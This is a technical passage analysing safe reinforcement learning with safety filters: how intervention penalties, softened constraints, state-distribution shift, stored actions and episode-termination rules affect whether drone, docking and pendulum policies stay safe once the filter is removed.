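| Filter, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 0.22% |

Without the filter, the policies committed fewer violations at higher values of $\alpha$ or $\beta$, though no setting eliminated them.

The policies at the two lower values of $\alpha$ scored slightly higher than the plain ones with the filter on but could barely fly without it, probably because they soon reached states that the filter had kept them out of during training. The reward at each step is $\exp(-2e^2)$, where $e$ is the distance in metres between the drone and the point it should be tracking. A drone that is 1 metre off earns 0.14, and one that is 2 metres off earns almost nothing. A drone flying perfectly would earn a return of 11.2 in about a quarter of a second.

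### Why the size of the penalty matters

In theory, any penalty $\alpha$ above zero should be enough to ensure that the best policy never needs a correction. If a policy proposes an unsafe action $a$ and the filter corrects it to $u$, proposing $u$ directly would have moved the drone in the same way and earned the same reward without the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument, but warn that in practice the result depends on $\alpha$ and that nothing guarantees a safe policy.

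A rough calculation suggests why a small penalty might have little effect. A Crazyflie weighs about 27 grams, so each rotor provides about 0.07 newtons of thrust in hover. If the corrections are in newtons, a large one of 0.1 newtons on every rotor has a squared size of 0.04. The penalty is then 0.004 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.04 at $\alpha=1$, compared with a reward of up to 1 for tracking the path. At $\alpha=10$ the penalty is 0.4, which is much easier for a learning algorithm to detect amid the random variation in return.

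At $\alpha=10$, the average return is the same with and without the filter, but the spread is 14.0 with it and 50.0 without it, so the flights were not the same. If the spread is a standard deviation, 14 of every 15 unfiltered flights may have scored 224 and the other scored 24, which gives an average of 210.7 and a spread of 49.9. That would mean all the policies crash occasionally. Four of the five seeds could also have averaged 235.7 and the fifth 110.7, which gives almost exactly the same figures but would mean one training run in five produced a poor policy. These problems call for different remedies, but the pooled figures are consistent with both.

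The policies at $\alpha=100$ changed least when the filter was removed. Their average return fell by 0.1, and the spread rose from 13.4 to 19.1. But with the filter on, they scored 11.7 points less than the policies at $\alpha=1$. Based on this table, a team would choose $\alpha=1$ if it intends to keep the filter, and $\alpha=10$ or 100 if it might have to remove it.

### Softened constraints

The filter in this experiment was allowed to break its own constraints on the state. MPSC sometimes has no solution, for instance when a disturbance has pushed the drone into a state from which no safe plan exists. The researchers softened these constraints so that the filter always returned an action. The plan may exceed a limit by an amount called the slack, which the filter's objective penalizes with a linear and a quadratic term.

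This weakens the argument that a filter-on test says nothing about the policy. Suppose full compliance needs a correction of size $\delta$, and each unit of slack $\varepsilon$ reduces the correction by one unit. The filter then minimises

$$(\delta-\varepsilon)^2+\ell\,\varepsilon+\rho\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon=\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{2\delta-\ell}{2(1+\rho)}\Bigr).$$

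With $\ell=8$ and $\rho=9$, a proposal that needs a correction of 4 produces no slack, so the filter enforces the limit exactly, but one that needs a correction of 10 produces a slack of 0.6. A policy that proposes extreme actions can therefore cause violations under a softened filter that a policy with milder proposals would never cause. A larger $\ell$ makes this less likely, and the range of the motors limits how extreme a sensible proposal can be.

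In the main experiment, about 0.22% of training steps broke a constraint with the filter on, or roughly one step in every two flights, and the figure hardly changed with $\alpha$. The researchers attribute these violations to the softening of the filter. Violations were more common, and varied more with $\alpha$, when they trained policies for the real drone in a simulation with added noise and randomised physics. In that simulation, 11.9% of training steps broke a constraint at $\alpha=0.1$, 6.3% at $\alpha=1$ and 2.7% at $\alpha=10$. The spreads are nearly as large as the averages or larger, so this is only weak evidence that violations fall as $\alpha$ rises, but one would expect such a fall if violations with a softened filter depend on the actions the policy proposes.

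Softening the filter also affects what a policy can learn, because the policy then reaches a few states outside the limits during training and perhaps learns something about getting back. A hard filter that works keeps it from ever reaching those states. Papers that publish filter-off results should therefore state whether the training filter was soft and how often it allowed a violation.

### A different filter in the test

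The filter that the researchers used in testing was not quite the one they used in training. An extended version of MPSC counts the corrections it expects to make over the next $M$ steps:

$$\min\ \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\|\pi(z_j)-u_j\|^2,$$

where $\pi(z_j)$ is the action the policy would propose in the predicted state $z_j$, and $w_j$ is a weight. The researchers set $M=1$ in training, so the filter considered only the current correction, and $M=2$ in testing. They found that looking one step further reduced chattering, in which the policy keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing back.

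In the filter-on tests, the policies ran with a filter they had not trained with. This doesn't affect the filter-off returns, but it does affect the difference between the two return columns, which is the usual measure of dependence on the filter. One extra step could not plausibly account for a drop from 214.1 to 31.2, but its effect could easily be larger than the 0.1-point difference between the two returns at $\alpha=100$. A test of dependence should use the training filter in the filter-on runs and report results with any improved filter separately.

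### When the reward requires a violation

In the drone experiment, the position limits that perfect tracking breaks were 5% tighter than the path itself. If the drone's position along one axis follows a sine wave, it is more than 95% of the way to its furthest point for

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.95)\approx 20\%$$

of the lap. With three axes, perfect tracking breaks a position limit for between 20% and 61% of the lap, depending on how much the three periods overlap. A filter-off evaluation of a perfect tracker would therefore find at least 50 unsafe steps in 250. Those violations would reflect the way the researchers set the task rather than any failure to fly.

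Yuan and colleagues deliberately built a similar task for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They call the task "impossible" because the constraints are narrower than the reference path. One controller learned a better model of the drone from data and found a compromise that stayed within the constraints. A PPO policy with a learned safety layer struggled to balance tracking against safety. This layer is a simpler filter that tries to prevent violations only at the next step. In a task like this, tracking error and violations have to be judged together, because a controller can reduce one by allowing more of the other.

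A useful check is to compare the highest return a fully compliant policy could earn, $R_{\text{safe}}$, with the highest return possible without constraints, $R_{\max}$. The difference is the incentive to violate the constraints. An average return above $R_{\text{safe}}$ proves that the policy broke a constraint, even without a violation count.

In the drone experiment, the incentive to break the position limits was surprisingly small. Along the longest axis, the path exceeds its limit by at most 0.1 metres. Even if the drone stopped at the limit on all three axes at once, it would earn about 0.97 for that step. Over a whole lap, a drone that respects the limits loses less than 1 point out of 250.

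Obeying the speed limit may lose the drone more points, depending on what "amplitude" means in the paper. If the 2-metre amplitude along the longest axis is the distance from the centre, a sine wave reaches 2.5 metres a second, above the limit of 2. If it is the full width of the path, the top speed is 1.3 metres a second. The second reading fits the real flights better, because the researchers used a 2-metre amplitude there with limits of 0.95 metres on either side of the centre. On the first reading, staying within both the speed and position limits along that axis would lose about 6 points, ignoring the time the drone needs to change speed.

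On either reading, a drone that obeys the constraints could in principle score well above 229.0, the best average in the table. So although perfect tracking requires violations, none of the policies flew well enough for that to explain their violations. That explanation is even weaker for the plain policies with $\beta=0.1$ or $\beta=1$, because exceeding a position limit gains them at most about 0.03 in a step and brings a penalty of 0.1 or 1. They violated constraints because PPO had not found a better policy.

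### Violations that appear only in a chart

The paper's results table gives averages and spreads for the returns, but the violations with the filter off appear only in a chart. The text has no numbers for them, only a statement that they fell as the penalties rose. It also doesn't separate the violations by constraint. A drone that flies 3 centimetres too wide at each end of the figure of eight and one that tumbles at 10 radians a second both count as violating a constraint, but only the second is likely to crash.

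The paper states that training episodes did not end at a violation, because ending them there had prevented the plain policies from learning. It doesn't say whether test episodes could end early, but the plain policies' test flights almost certainly continued after a violation. These policies broke constraints in most of their training steps, so an episode that ended at the first violation would normally have been short. But each step earns at most 1, so an average return of 222.1 requires an average of at least 222 steps.

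The returns of the collapsed policies don't show whether something else, such as a crash, could end a flight. A return of 11.2 could come from a drone that hit the ground after 15 steps, ending the episode, or from one that spent most of its 250 steps far from the path. The first could have at most 15 unsafe steps and the second nearly 250. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the released code should check which conditions end an episode before comparing violation counts across values of $\alpha$.

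### What the experiment shows about internalised safety

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on, even for policies trained with a penalty for corrections, because removing it gives up the safety guarantee and may reduce performance. Their results support the safety concern at every value of $\alpha$. Removing the filter also reduced performance at $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, but hardly changed the average return at the higher values. The method achieved their aim of improving the policy and filter as one system.

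The experiment offers some evidence that the policies internalised safety. Violations without the filter fell as $\alpha$ rose, so the penalty appears to have changed the policies' own behaviour. But violations also fell as $\beta$ rose among the plain policies, which had no filter. Any sufficiently large penalty for unsafe behaviour may have this effect, and the filter's main contribution may have been to make training safer and faster. Deciding between these explanations would require violation counts for both groups at similar returns, such as the plain policies with $\beta=1$ (206.8) and the filter-trained ones with $\alpha=100$ (202.3).

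The results also don't isolate the filter's effect on the policy. The researchers tested each of the three training changes separately and in combination, but they report filter-off returns only for policies trained with all three or with none. The collapse at $\alpha=0.1$ could come from the corrected actions, from the restricted starting states in training, or from both. A policy that always starts in a state with a safe way out gets little practice in difficult states, whether or not a filter corrects it. The researchers also report no filter-off result at $\alpha=0$, where the policy gets no signal that the filter has changed its actions.

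The tests on the real drone do not settle the question either. The researchers flew each of five settings five times with the filter on. The filter-trained policies averaged between 305.5 and 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for the plain policy with no penalty and 311.7 for the one with $\beta=1$. The researchers report no real flights of the filter-trained policies without the filter, understandably, since some of those policies could hardly fly without it in simulation.

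## Why the states change when the filter is removed

Without the safety filter, the system executes actions that the filter would have corrected. Each of these actions leads to a different next state than the corrected action would have, which affects every later state. A filter-off evaluation therefore tests the policy partly in states it never visited in training, which is probably why some of the drone policies collapsed.

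### Two distributions of states

For episodes of $T$ steps, the distribution of visited states is

$$d(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t=s),$$

which is the expected share of steps that the system spends in state $s$. Let $d^{\text{on}}$ be this distribution when the environment receives the filtered action $\phi(s_t,a_t)$, and $d^{\text{off}}$ the distribution when it receives the policy's own action $a_t$.

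Training with a filter maximises the reward over $d^{\text{on}}$, but a filter-off evaluation measures the cost over $d^{\text{off}}$. A state that never occurs under $d^{\text{on}}$ contributes nothing to the training objective, so training does not optimise the policy's action there. The neural network still outputs an action for that state, as it does for any input, but the action is a by-product of what the network learned about other states.

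The two distributions differ only because of interventions. If both tests start from the same state and involve no randomness, the two runs are identical until step $\tau$, when the filter would first change an action. This limits how far apart the distributions can be:

$$\frac12\sum_s\bigl|d^{\text{on}}(s)-d^{\text{off}}(s)\bigr|\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(\tau<t).$$

The left side is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no states in common. If each step before the first intervention has a 1% chance of needing one, the right side is 0.37 for episodes of 100 steps and 0.90 for episodes of 1,000. These values are upper limits, and a policy that recovers quickly will stay well below them. But a policy that rarely needs its filter can still spend most of a long episode in unfamiliar states.

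### A target on the boundary

For example, suppose a trolley starts at 0 on a straight track and must not pass the 1-metre mark. It can move up to 0.1 metres toward the mark per step, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The reward is highest at the mark. The trained policy outputs a 0.1-metre forward move at every position it visited in training.

With the filter, the trolley reaches the mark in 10 steps. At each of the other 190 steps, the policy outputs a forward move and the filter replaces it with zero. No policy could earn a higher return, and the cost is zero.

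Without the filter, step 11 takes the trolley to 1.1 metres, where it has never been. What happens next depends on the network's output at positions beyond the mark:

| Action beyond the mark | Result | Unsafe steps | Incursions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward 0.1 metres | The trolley runs on to 20 metres | 190 | 1 |
| Back 0.1 metres | It alternates between 1.0 and 1.1 metres | 95 | 95 |
| Back 0.3 metres | It returns to 0.8 metres and drives forward again | 48 | 48 |

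As in the wall example, the filter-on logs are identical, so the filter-off result could be 48 or 190 by luck.

The policy proposes an unsafe action at the mark, where it spent most of its training. It may also recover badly from positions beyond the mark, where it never trained. Correcting the action at the mark alone prevents every violation in this example, because the trolley then never gets past the mark. Correcting only the recovery still leaves 48 unsafe steps.

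In a less predictable environment, the time a policy spends in violation depends on both how often it leaves the safe region and how quickly it returns. Suppose it leaves with probability $p$ at each safe step and returns with probability $q$ at each unsafe step. In the long run, it spends a share $p/(p+q)$ of its time in violation. With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.2$, this is about 5%. If $q$ is only 0.01, it is 50%, even though the policy is no more likely to make a mistake in the states it knows.

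### What the training data record

When the filter corrects an action, the training software has to decide what to store. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes four options. At the 1-metre mark, where the reward is 1 and the penalty for an intervention is $p$, they produce these records:

| Stored data | Record at the mark | What the policy can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Moved forward, earned 1, stayed at the mark | Pushing against the limit does no harm |
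| Proposed action with a penalty | Moved forward, earned $1-p$, stayed at the mark | Pushing costs $p$ |
| Corrected action | Stood still, earned 1, stayed at the mark | Standing still works |
| Both | The penalised record and the corrected one | Standing still is better than pushing |

The first record is false for a trolley without a filter. The third is true, but the learning algorithm must still estimate the value of moving forward without direct evidence. All four records can affect the first fault, but none includes a position beyond the mark, so they provide no training in recovery.

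Hamilton and colleagues planned, but did not test, an option that also stores a simulated result of the unsafe action. From that result, the policy could learn that moving forward leads to 1.1 metres, but not how to get back.

Which action to store also depends on the learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it can learn from actions that another controller chose. PPO is on-policy and assumes that the stored actions came from the current policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore say that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action.

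A short calculation shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A basic policy-gradient update, the kind on which PPO builds, moves the mean in proportion to

$$A\,\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $b$ is the stored action and $A$, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected. If $b$ is the proposed action, it falls on either side of $\mu$ equally often, so the updates cancel out unless one side leads to better results. If $b$ is the corrected action and $\mu$ is unsafe, $b$ is always on the safe side. A good outcome then pulls the mean towards safety, but a bad outcome pushes it further into the unsafe range. The further away $\mu$ gets, the larger these pushes become, so the policy can run away from the safe actions it was supposed to copy.

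### Docking and pendulum experiments

Hamilton and colleagues tested several of these options in an early and unusually large study. They used PPO and SAC to train 880 agents, with 10 random seeds for each of 88 settings, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some agents trained without a filter. The others trained with one and stored the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, or the corrected action. The researchers tested each finished policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

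In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres a second. A speed limit falls as it approaches, from about 0.46 metres a second at a distance of 125 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. The main results used PPO and a filter that switches to a backup controller when a simulation shows that this is necessary:

| Task and training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
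|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking, penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking, penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Pendulum, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum, penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 2D agents trained without a penalty show how much the states can change. With the filter on, episodes averaged 483 steps, and the filter intervened at an average of 137 of them, or 28%. With the filter off, the spacecraft broke a constraint at 148 of 176 steps, or 84%. Speed carries over from one step to the next, so a correction keeps the spacecraft slower for a while. Without the filter, the spacecraft stays too fast until the policy brakes.

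Part of the drop in success would have occurred even if the agents had not trained with the filter. PPO agents trained on the same task with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded in 73% of episodes when tested with the filter and 27% without it. Compared with these agents, the filter-trained agents did slightly better without the filter and much better with it.

The pendulum results in the table are weak evidence that agents can train with a filter without coming to depend on it. The reward was highest when the pendulum stood upright, which was also the safest position. In the filter-on tests, the filter never intervened, even for agents trained without one. With no interventions, $d^{\text{on}}$ and $d^{\text{off}}$ are the same, so removing the filter could not have changed the results.

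When the filter was removed, the average return of PPO pendulum agents that had stored the corrected action during training fell from 851 to 307. Their average episode length fell from 200 steps to 65, because an episode ended when the pendulum tilted too far. SAC agents trained in the same way scored about 985 with and without the filter, as one would expect if the problem comes from training an on-policy algorithm such as PPO on actions that its policy did not choose.

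In 2D docking, corrected-action PPO agents never succeeded with three of the four filters, whether or not the filter was on, and succeeded at most 2% of the time with the fourth. With one of the filters, the average correction was 12.8. Each of the two thrust components ranges from −1 to 1, so two permitted actions can be at most 2.8 apart. If the correction is the distance between the proposed and applied thrust, the proposals had drifted far outside the permitted range. Such large corrections point to runaway updates as the cause of the failure, whereas Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter prevented these agents from exploring.

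The SAC docking results are harder to interpret. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence was more common with PPO, but their SAC agents docked in at most 6% of 2D episodes even with the filter on, so removing it could lower their success rate only slightly. Without the filter, the SAC agents often had more violations than the PPO agents. In the table above, the SAC agents trained with the filter but without a penalty had 357 violations per episode.

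### Why the penalty worked with some filters

The appendix gives results for four docking filters. Two switch to a backup controller and two use projection. In each pair, one has a formula for the safe set, and the other simulates the backup controller to check whether it could keep the spacecraft safe. These are the PPO agents trained with a penalty:

| Task and filter | Success with the filter | Success without the filter | Interventions per episode | Violations per episode without the filter |
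|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, formula | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2D, switching, simulation | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108.1 | 147.6 |
| 2D, projection, formula | 0.93 | 0.80 | 198.6 | 152.8 |
| 2D, projection, simulation | 0.95 | 0.77 | 204.7 | 156.4 |
| 3D, switching, formula | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3D, switching, simulation | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 3D, projection, formula | 0.89 | 0.89 | 65.2 | 6.0 |

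In the eighth setting, 3D docking with projection and simulation, the filter intervened at practically every step. Three groups of agents trained in different ways had identical average return and episode length with the filter on, because the filter was in effect controlling the spacecraft. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations docked in 3% of episodes when this filter was on and 80% when it was off.

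Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the switching filter with a formula is the best for training. They argue that switching filters leave the agent more room to explore because they wait until the last moment to intervene. The published returns suggest another explanation, that this filter let the spacecraft speed.

A spacecraft that docks earns 1 point for docking and 0.0125 for each metre it gains, or about 2.6 points at most. In 2D, agents trained with this filter and no penalty docked in 85% of filter-on tests, yet their average return was −22.5. The test deducts 0.001 points for each intervention, so their 242 interventions per episode account for only 0.24 points. Only the speeding penalty, at least 0.1 points per step, is large enough to explain the rest. The missing 24 points are almost exactly 0.1 for each intervention, so the filter seems to have held the spacecraft slightly above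 the speed limit.

Agents trained with a penalty lost points for speeding as well as for interventions, so with this filter they lost about 0.101 points per intervention. With the 2D switching filter that used simulation, the returns show no sign of speeding, so an intervention lowered the reward by only 0.001. This hundredfold difference could explain why only the first group stopped triggering its filter. The 3D version of the simulation filter also appears to have allowed speeding, and agents trained with a penalty did well without that filter.

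This explanation is only an inference from averages, and the filters differ in other ways. Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work. Repeating the 2D experiment with a penalty of 0.1 per intervention would test this explanation directly.

### Treating the filter as part of the environment or the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways of training with a projection filter. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the learning algorithm receives only the results of its proposed actions. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm differentiates through it to compute how a change in the proposed action would change the applied action.

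Action aliasing, where several unsafe proposals lead to the same applied action, causes problems in both designs. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the return following an action. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives the same value to every proposal that the filter maps to the same action. The critic is therefore flat across those proposals, and the policy has no gradient to follow among them.

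If the filter is part of the policy, the problem appears in the derivative. Suppose an action has two components and the first must not exceed zero. For an unsafe proposal, the filter's output and its matrix of derivatives are

$$\phi(a_1,a_2)=(0,a_2),\qquad \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial a}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The algorithm can improve $a_2$, but it receives no signal about $a_1$, the component that makes the proposal unsafe.

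Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a quadrotor in one fixed state, where the best action is also safe. Without a filter, the policy reached that action after 50 updates. When the filter was part of the environment, the policy's proposed actions never entered the safe set. When the filter was part of the policy, the proposed actions did not improve in the direction that the projection removes. So a policy trained with a filter can still propose unsafe actions even when the best action is safe.

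The researchers prove that the best achievable return for the policy and filter together is the same in both designs. At the 1-metre mark, "forward" and "stand still" are both optimal proposals if the filter is on, so the theorem doesn't imply that the policy will propose the one that is safe without the filter.

In experiments with TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one action in each state, placing the filter in the environment worked better on three of four tasks. A real critic's errors can leave a slope where an ideal critic would be flat, whereas the zero in the derivative is always there. For A2C, an algorithm that draws its actions at random and learns only the value of states, the two designs produced identical updates.

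Penalizing corrections improves both designs, but the form of the penalty affects the results when the filter is removed. When the filter is part of the policy, a common method adds a loss proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. This loss pulls proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set, where a small error can make them unsafe again. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict future penalties, which can move proposals further inside the safe set. With these changes, the filter-in-policy design matched or beat the alternative on return, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

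In this design, the saved policy includes the filter as its last layer, so a filter-off test has to use the action from before that layer.

### Constraining imaginary violations

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, aim directly at policies that stay safe after the filter is gone. Their algorithm, S-3PO, trains with a filter and uses a model to calculate what would have happened without each correction. Let $e(s)$ be a safety index that is positive when a state is unsafe, and let $f$ be the model of the system. The "imaginary cost" of a proposal $a_t$ that the filter changes to $u_t$ is

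$$\Delta_t=e\bigl(f(s_t,a_t)\bigr)-e\bigl(f(s_t,u_t)\bigr).$$

For the trolley, a simple index is $e(x)=x-1$. At the mark, the proposed action would take the trolley to 1.1 metres and the corrected action to 1.0, so the imaginary cost is 0.1. At 0.5 metres, the filter changes nothing and the imaginary cost is zero.

The imaginary cost measures the effect of a correction on safety, while the usual penalty measures its size. Turning a steering wheel by 10 degrees has little effect on a car at walking pace but a large effect at high speed. In one test with four hazards, S-3PO had a lower cost rate with the imaginary cost than with a cost based on the size of the correction.

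S-3PO limits the largest imaginary cost in an episode, so many safe steps can't offset one dangerous proposal. Sun and colleagues prove that if a run starts in a safe state and its imaginary cost is never positive, the same run without the filter is safe. The filter never intervenes in such a run, so removing it changes nothing. But the algorithm controls only the average of this maximum over episodes. Once a proposal has a positive imaginary cost, the runs with and without the filter can diverge, and the proof no longer applies.

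The researchers tested the policies without the filter in nine settings, where simulated robots drove or walked to goals. The average episode cost was zero in four settings and at most 0.031 in three more. It was 0.171 for a simple robot among eight hazards and 0.344 for a two-legged walker. The walker's cost was higher than the 0.240 of a policy trained by a standard algorithm with no filter. The walker's filter was also unreliable, with an average cost of 0.267 during the last stage of training.

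These results come from only two seeds per setting. The cost rates in the paper's tables add little, because the researchers define them over all of training and give the same values for training and evaluation. The intervention rates are more informative. With eight hazards, the filter intervened at 34% of steps for a standard algorithm trained with it and at 3.4% for S-3PO. For the walker, both rates were about 3.2%, so the imaginary cost had not reduced how often the filter intervened.

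### Running the filter in shadow mode

A violation count doesn't show which of the two faults caused the violations. Shadow mode can help. The filter calculates its correction at every step of a filter-off test, but the environment receives the policy's own action. The researcher then compares two intervention rates, each of the form

$$k(d)=\sum_s d(s)\,\mathbf 1\bigl[\phi(s,\pi(s))\ne\pi(s)\bigr],$$

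where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the filter would change the proposal and 0 otherwise. On filter-on states, $k(d^{\text{on}})$ is the ordinary intervention rate. On filter-off states, $k(d^{\text{off}})$ is the shadow rate.

| Rate on filter-on states | Rate on filter-off states | Violations without the filter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Few | The policy rarely needs the filter |
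| High | High | Many | It makes unsafe proposals in familiar states |
| Low | High | Many | It makes rare mistakes and recovers badly |
| High | High | Few | The filter is overcautious |
| High | Low | Few | The filter held the policy in places where it needed correction |

The last pattern can occur when a hazard lies between a robot and its goal. With the filter on, the robot may push against the edge of the hazard for 200 steps, which produces 200 interventions. With the filter off, it may cross the hazard in 10 steps and reach the goal. This produces 10 violations, far fewer than one would expect from the 200 interventions.

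The docking results show why intervention rates need to be read alongside violations. With the formula-based 2D projection filter on, PPO agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations triggered 135 interventions per episode, and agents trained with the filter and a penalty triggered 199. The average corrections were similar, at 0.24 and 0.27. But when tested without the filter, the first group committed 1.2 violations per episode and the second 152.8. The filter had corrected many actions from the first group that would not have led to a violation.

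Numerical solvers can change a safe action very slightly, so researchers should ignore differences below a small tolerance, set in advance, when they calculate the shadow rate. Once the system has left the filter's safe set, the filter may have no safe action to choose. Researchers should count steps outside the set separately and report how long the policy takes to return, which measures its recovery directly. For model predictive safety certification, the shadow filter also has to compute a new plan from each state, because the system has not followed the filter's earlier plan.

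Comparing the tests can also expose a faulty measurement. In 3D docking with the switching filter that used a formula, agents trained with a penalty triggered no interventions in any test with the filter on, but averaged 1.0 violations per episode without it. Removing a filter that never changes an action can't cause a violation, so either the filter missed events that the test counted as violations, or the two tests differed in some other way.

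## Ending the episode at the first violation or letting it run

Two tests of the same policy can also differ in the rule that ends an episode. Some environments stop at the first violation, while others record the cost and continue until the time limit. The rule seldom matters with the filter on, because a working filter prevents the violation that would end the episode. Without the filter, the rule can change the cost, the return and the episode length by a factor of ten or more.

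### One policy under two rules

Suppose a policy has an independent chance $p$ of a violation at each step, each violation lasts one step, and the time limit is $T$ steps. If episodes run on, the expected cost is $pT$. If they stop at the first violation, an episode's cost can only be 0 or 1, so the expected cost is the chance of at least one violation:

$$1-(1-p)^T .$$

The expected length of a stopped episode is this number divided by $p$. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the results are:

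| Chance of a violation per step | Cost if episodes run on | Cost if they stop | Length if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 952 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 | 632 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.00 | 10 |

The two rules give nearly the same cost for a very safe policy but not for worse ones, because the stopped cost can't rise above 1. The policies in the last two rows have the same stopped cost, although one violates the constraint ten times as often. A cost limit of 25 is meaningless when episodes stop at the first violation, since every policy satisfies it. Stopping also changes the return. If each step earns a reward of 1, the policy with $p=0.01$ has a return of 1,000 when its episodes run on and about 100 when they stop.

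The cost rate is the same under both rules only when each violation lasts a single step. For $p=0.01$ it is then 0.01 either way, because stopping reduces the cost and the number of steps by the same factor. Suppose instead that a policy has a 0.001 chance of entering a violation at each safe step and then stays in violation for 20 steps on average. An episode that runs on has an average cost of about 19, a rate of 0.019. An episode that stops at the first violation has an average cost of about 0.63 over 632 steps, a rate of 0.001. The rates differ because the continued rate measures how much time the policy spends in violation, while the stopped rate measures only how often it enters one.

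The rule can even reverse a comparison:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering a violation per safe step | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Average stay in violation | 100 steps | 5 steps |
| Cost if episodes stop | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Cost if episodes run on | 43 | 10 |

Policy A resembles a filter-trained policy that has never practiced recovering from a violation. Ending the episode at the first violation hides that weakness and makes A look like the safer policy.

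### Violations with no way back

The best argument for ending the episode at the first violation is that some violations are unrecoverable. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish these, such as crashing the vehicle, from recoverable ones, such as exceeding a speed limit. A crude simulator may let a crashed vehicle drive away, but a real vehicle probably couldn't. If the simulation continues, the agent also has to learn what to do after a crash, which is a useless skill. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published comparisons, they found that some had made the unfiltered agents learn this. The filtered agents looked better partly because they never crashed and so never had to learn it.

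Their pendulum task ends the episode as soon as the pendulum tilts more than 1 radian from upright, because otherwise the agent would have to learn to swing it back up as well as balance it. Their docking task uses both rules. A spacecraft that exceeds its speed limit can slow down, so the episode continues, but arriving at the target too fast counts as a crash and ends the episode.

In the docking task, the filter's speed limit is about 0.24 metres a second, but the docking limit is 0.2. A spacecraft that arrives at 0.22 therefore obeys the filter's limit and still crashes. A filter prevents early endings only if its constraints rule out the events that end an episode.

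Whether a violation is recoverable depends on what the simulated event represents. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot that enters a hazard area can drive out again. If the area represents wet paint, the steps the robot spends there are worth counting, but if it represents a cliff edge, only the first step is meaningful.

A third way to count an unrecoverable event is to assign a cost of 1 to every step left in the episode. A policy with a 0.01 chance of crashing at each step then has an expected cost of about 901, compared with 1 if the count stops at the crash and 10 if the simulator lets it keep driving. This method has some merit because a policy that crashes later gets a lower cost, but readers who don't know the convention could mistake the 901 for separate violations.

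### Full episodes for one agent, short ones for the other

Hamilton and colleagues require the same terminal conditions for filtered and unfiltered agents, but the agents' training can still differ greatly.

With one million training steps, a time limit of 1,000 steps per episode and a rule that ends each episode at the first violation, an agent with a valid filter completes 1,000 full episodes. An unfiltered agent with a 0.01 chance of violation per step gets about 10,000 episodes, but only about 66 of them reach step 500. Its training data therefore include ten times as many starting states but very little of the second half of the task. Its episodes lengthen only once it gets better at avoiding violations.

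This probably explains why stopping at violations kept the unfiltered drone policies of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues from converging. If the drone's position along the longest axis follows one sine wave per lap, a drone that starts at the centre and tracks the path perfectly breaks the position limit after about 50 of the 250 steps. Better tracking would therefore have ended the episode sooner, whereas a filtered drone could train on the whole lap.

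Even with the filter, some of the drone's flights would have ended early, because the softened filter allowed violations at about 0.22% of training steps. If these violations were independent, 42% of filtered flights would have ended early. The true figure is probably lower, because violations tend to come in clusters.

When training episodes end at the first violation, the unfiltered agent loses all the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. If the reward is positive, this strongly teaches it to avoid violations, an advantage the filtered agent never gets. The filtered agent first experiences an episode ending this way in a filter-off test that stops at violations.

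### When ending early pays

If the reward is negative, the lesson is the wrong one. The pendulum's reward was originally a penalty for tilting, moving and using force, so its highest possible value was zero. Suppose an agent balances imperfectly and loses 0.3 points per step, or 60 over a full episode of 200 steps. By letting the pendulum fall within 10 steps, at a loss of 1 point per step, it would lose only 10. Hamilton and colleagues therefore added a constant of 5:

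$$r_t=5-(\theta_t^2+0.1\,\omega_t^2+0.001\,u_t^2),$$

where $\theta$ is the tilt, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $u$ the control input. Balancing now earns 940 points and falling earns 40.

The constant may have made little difference to half of their agents. The listed PPO settings for the pendulum include a discount factor of zero, so those agents learned only from the immediate reward. Adding the same number to every reward could hardly have changed which action looked best. The constant would have mattered a great deal for SAC, which had a discount factor of 0.99.

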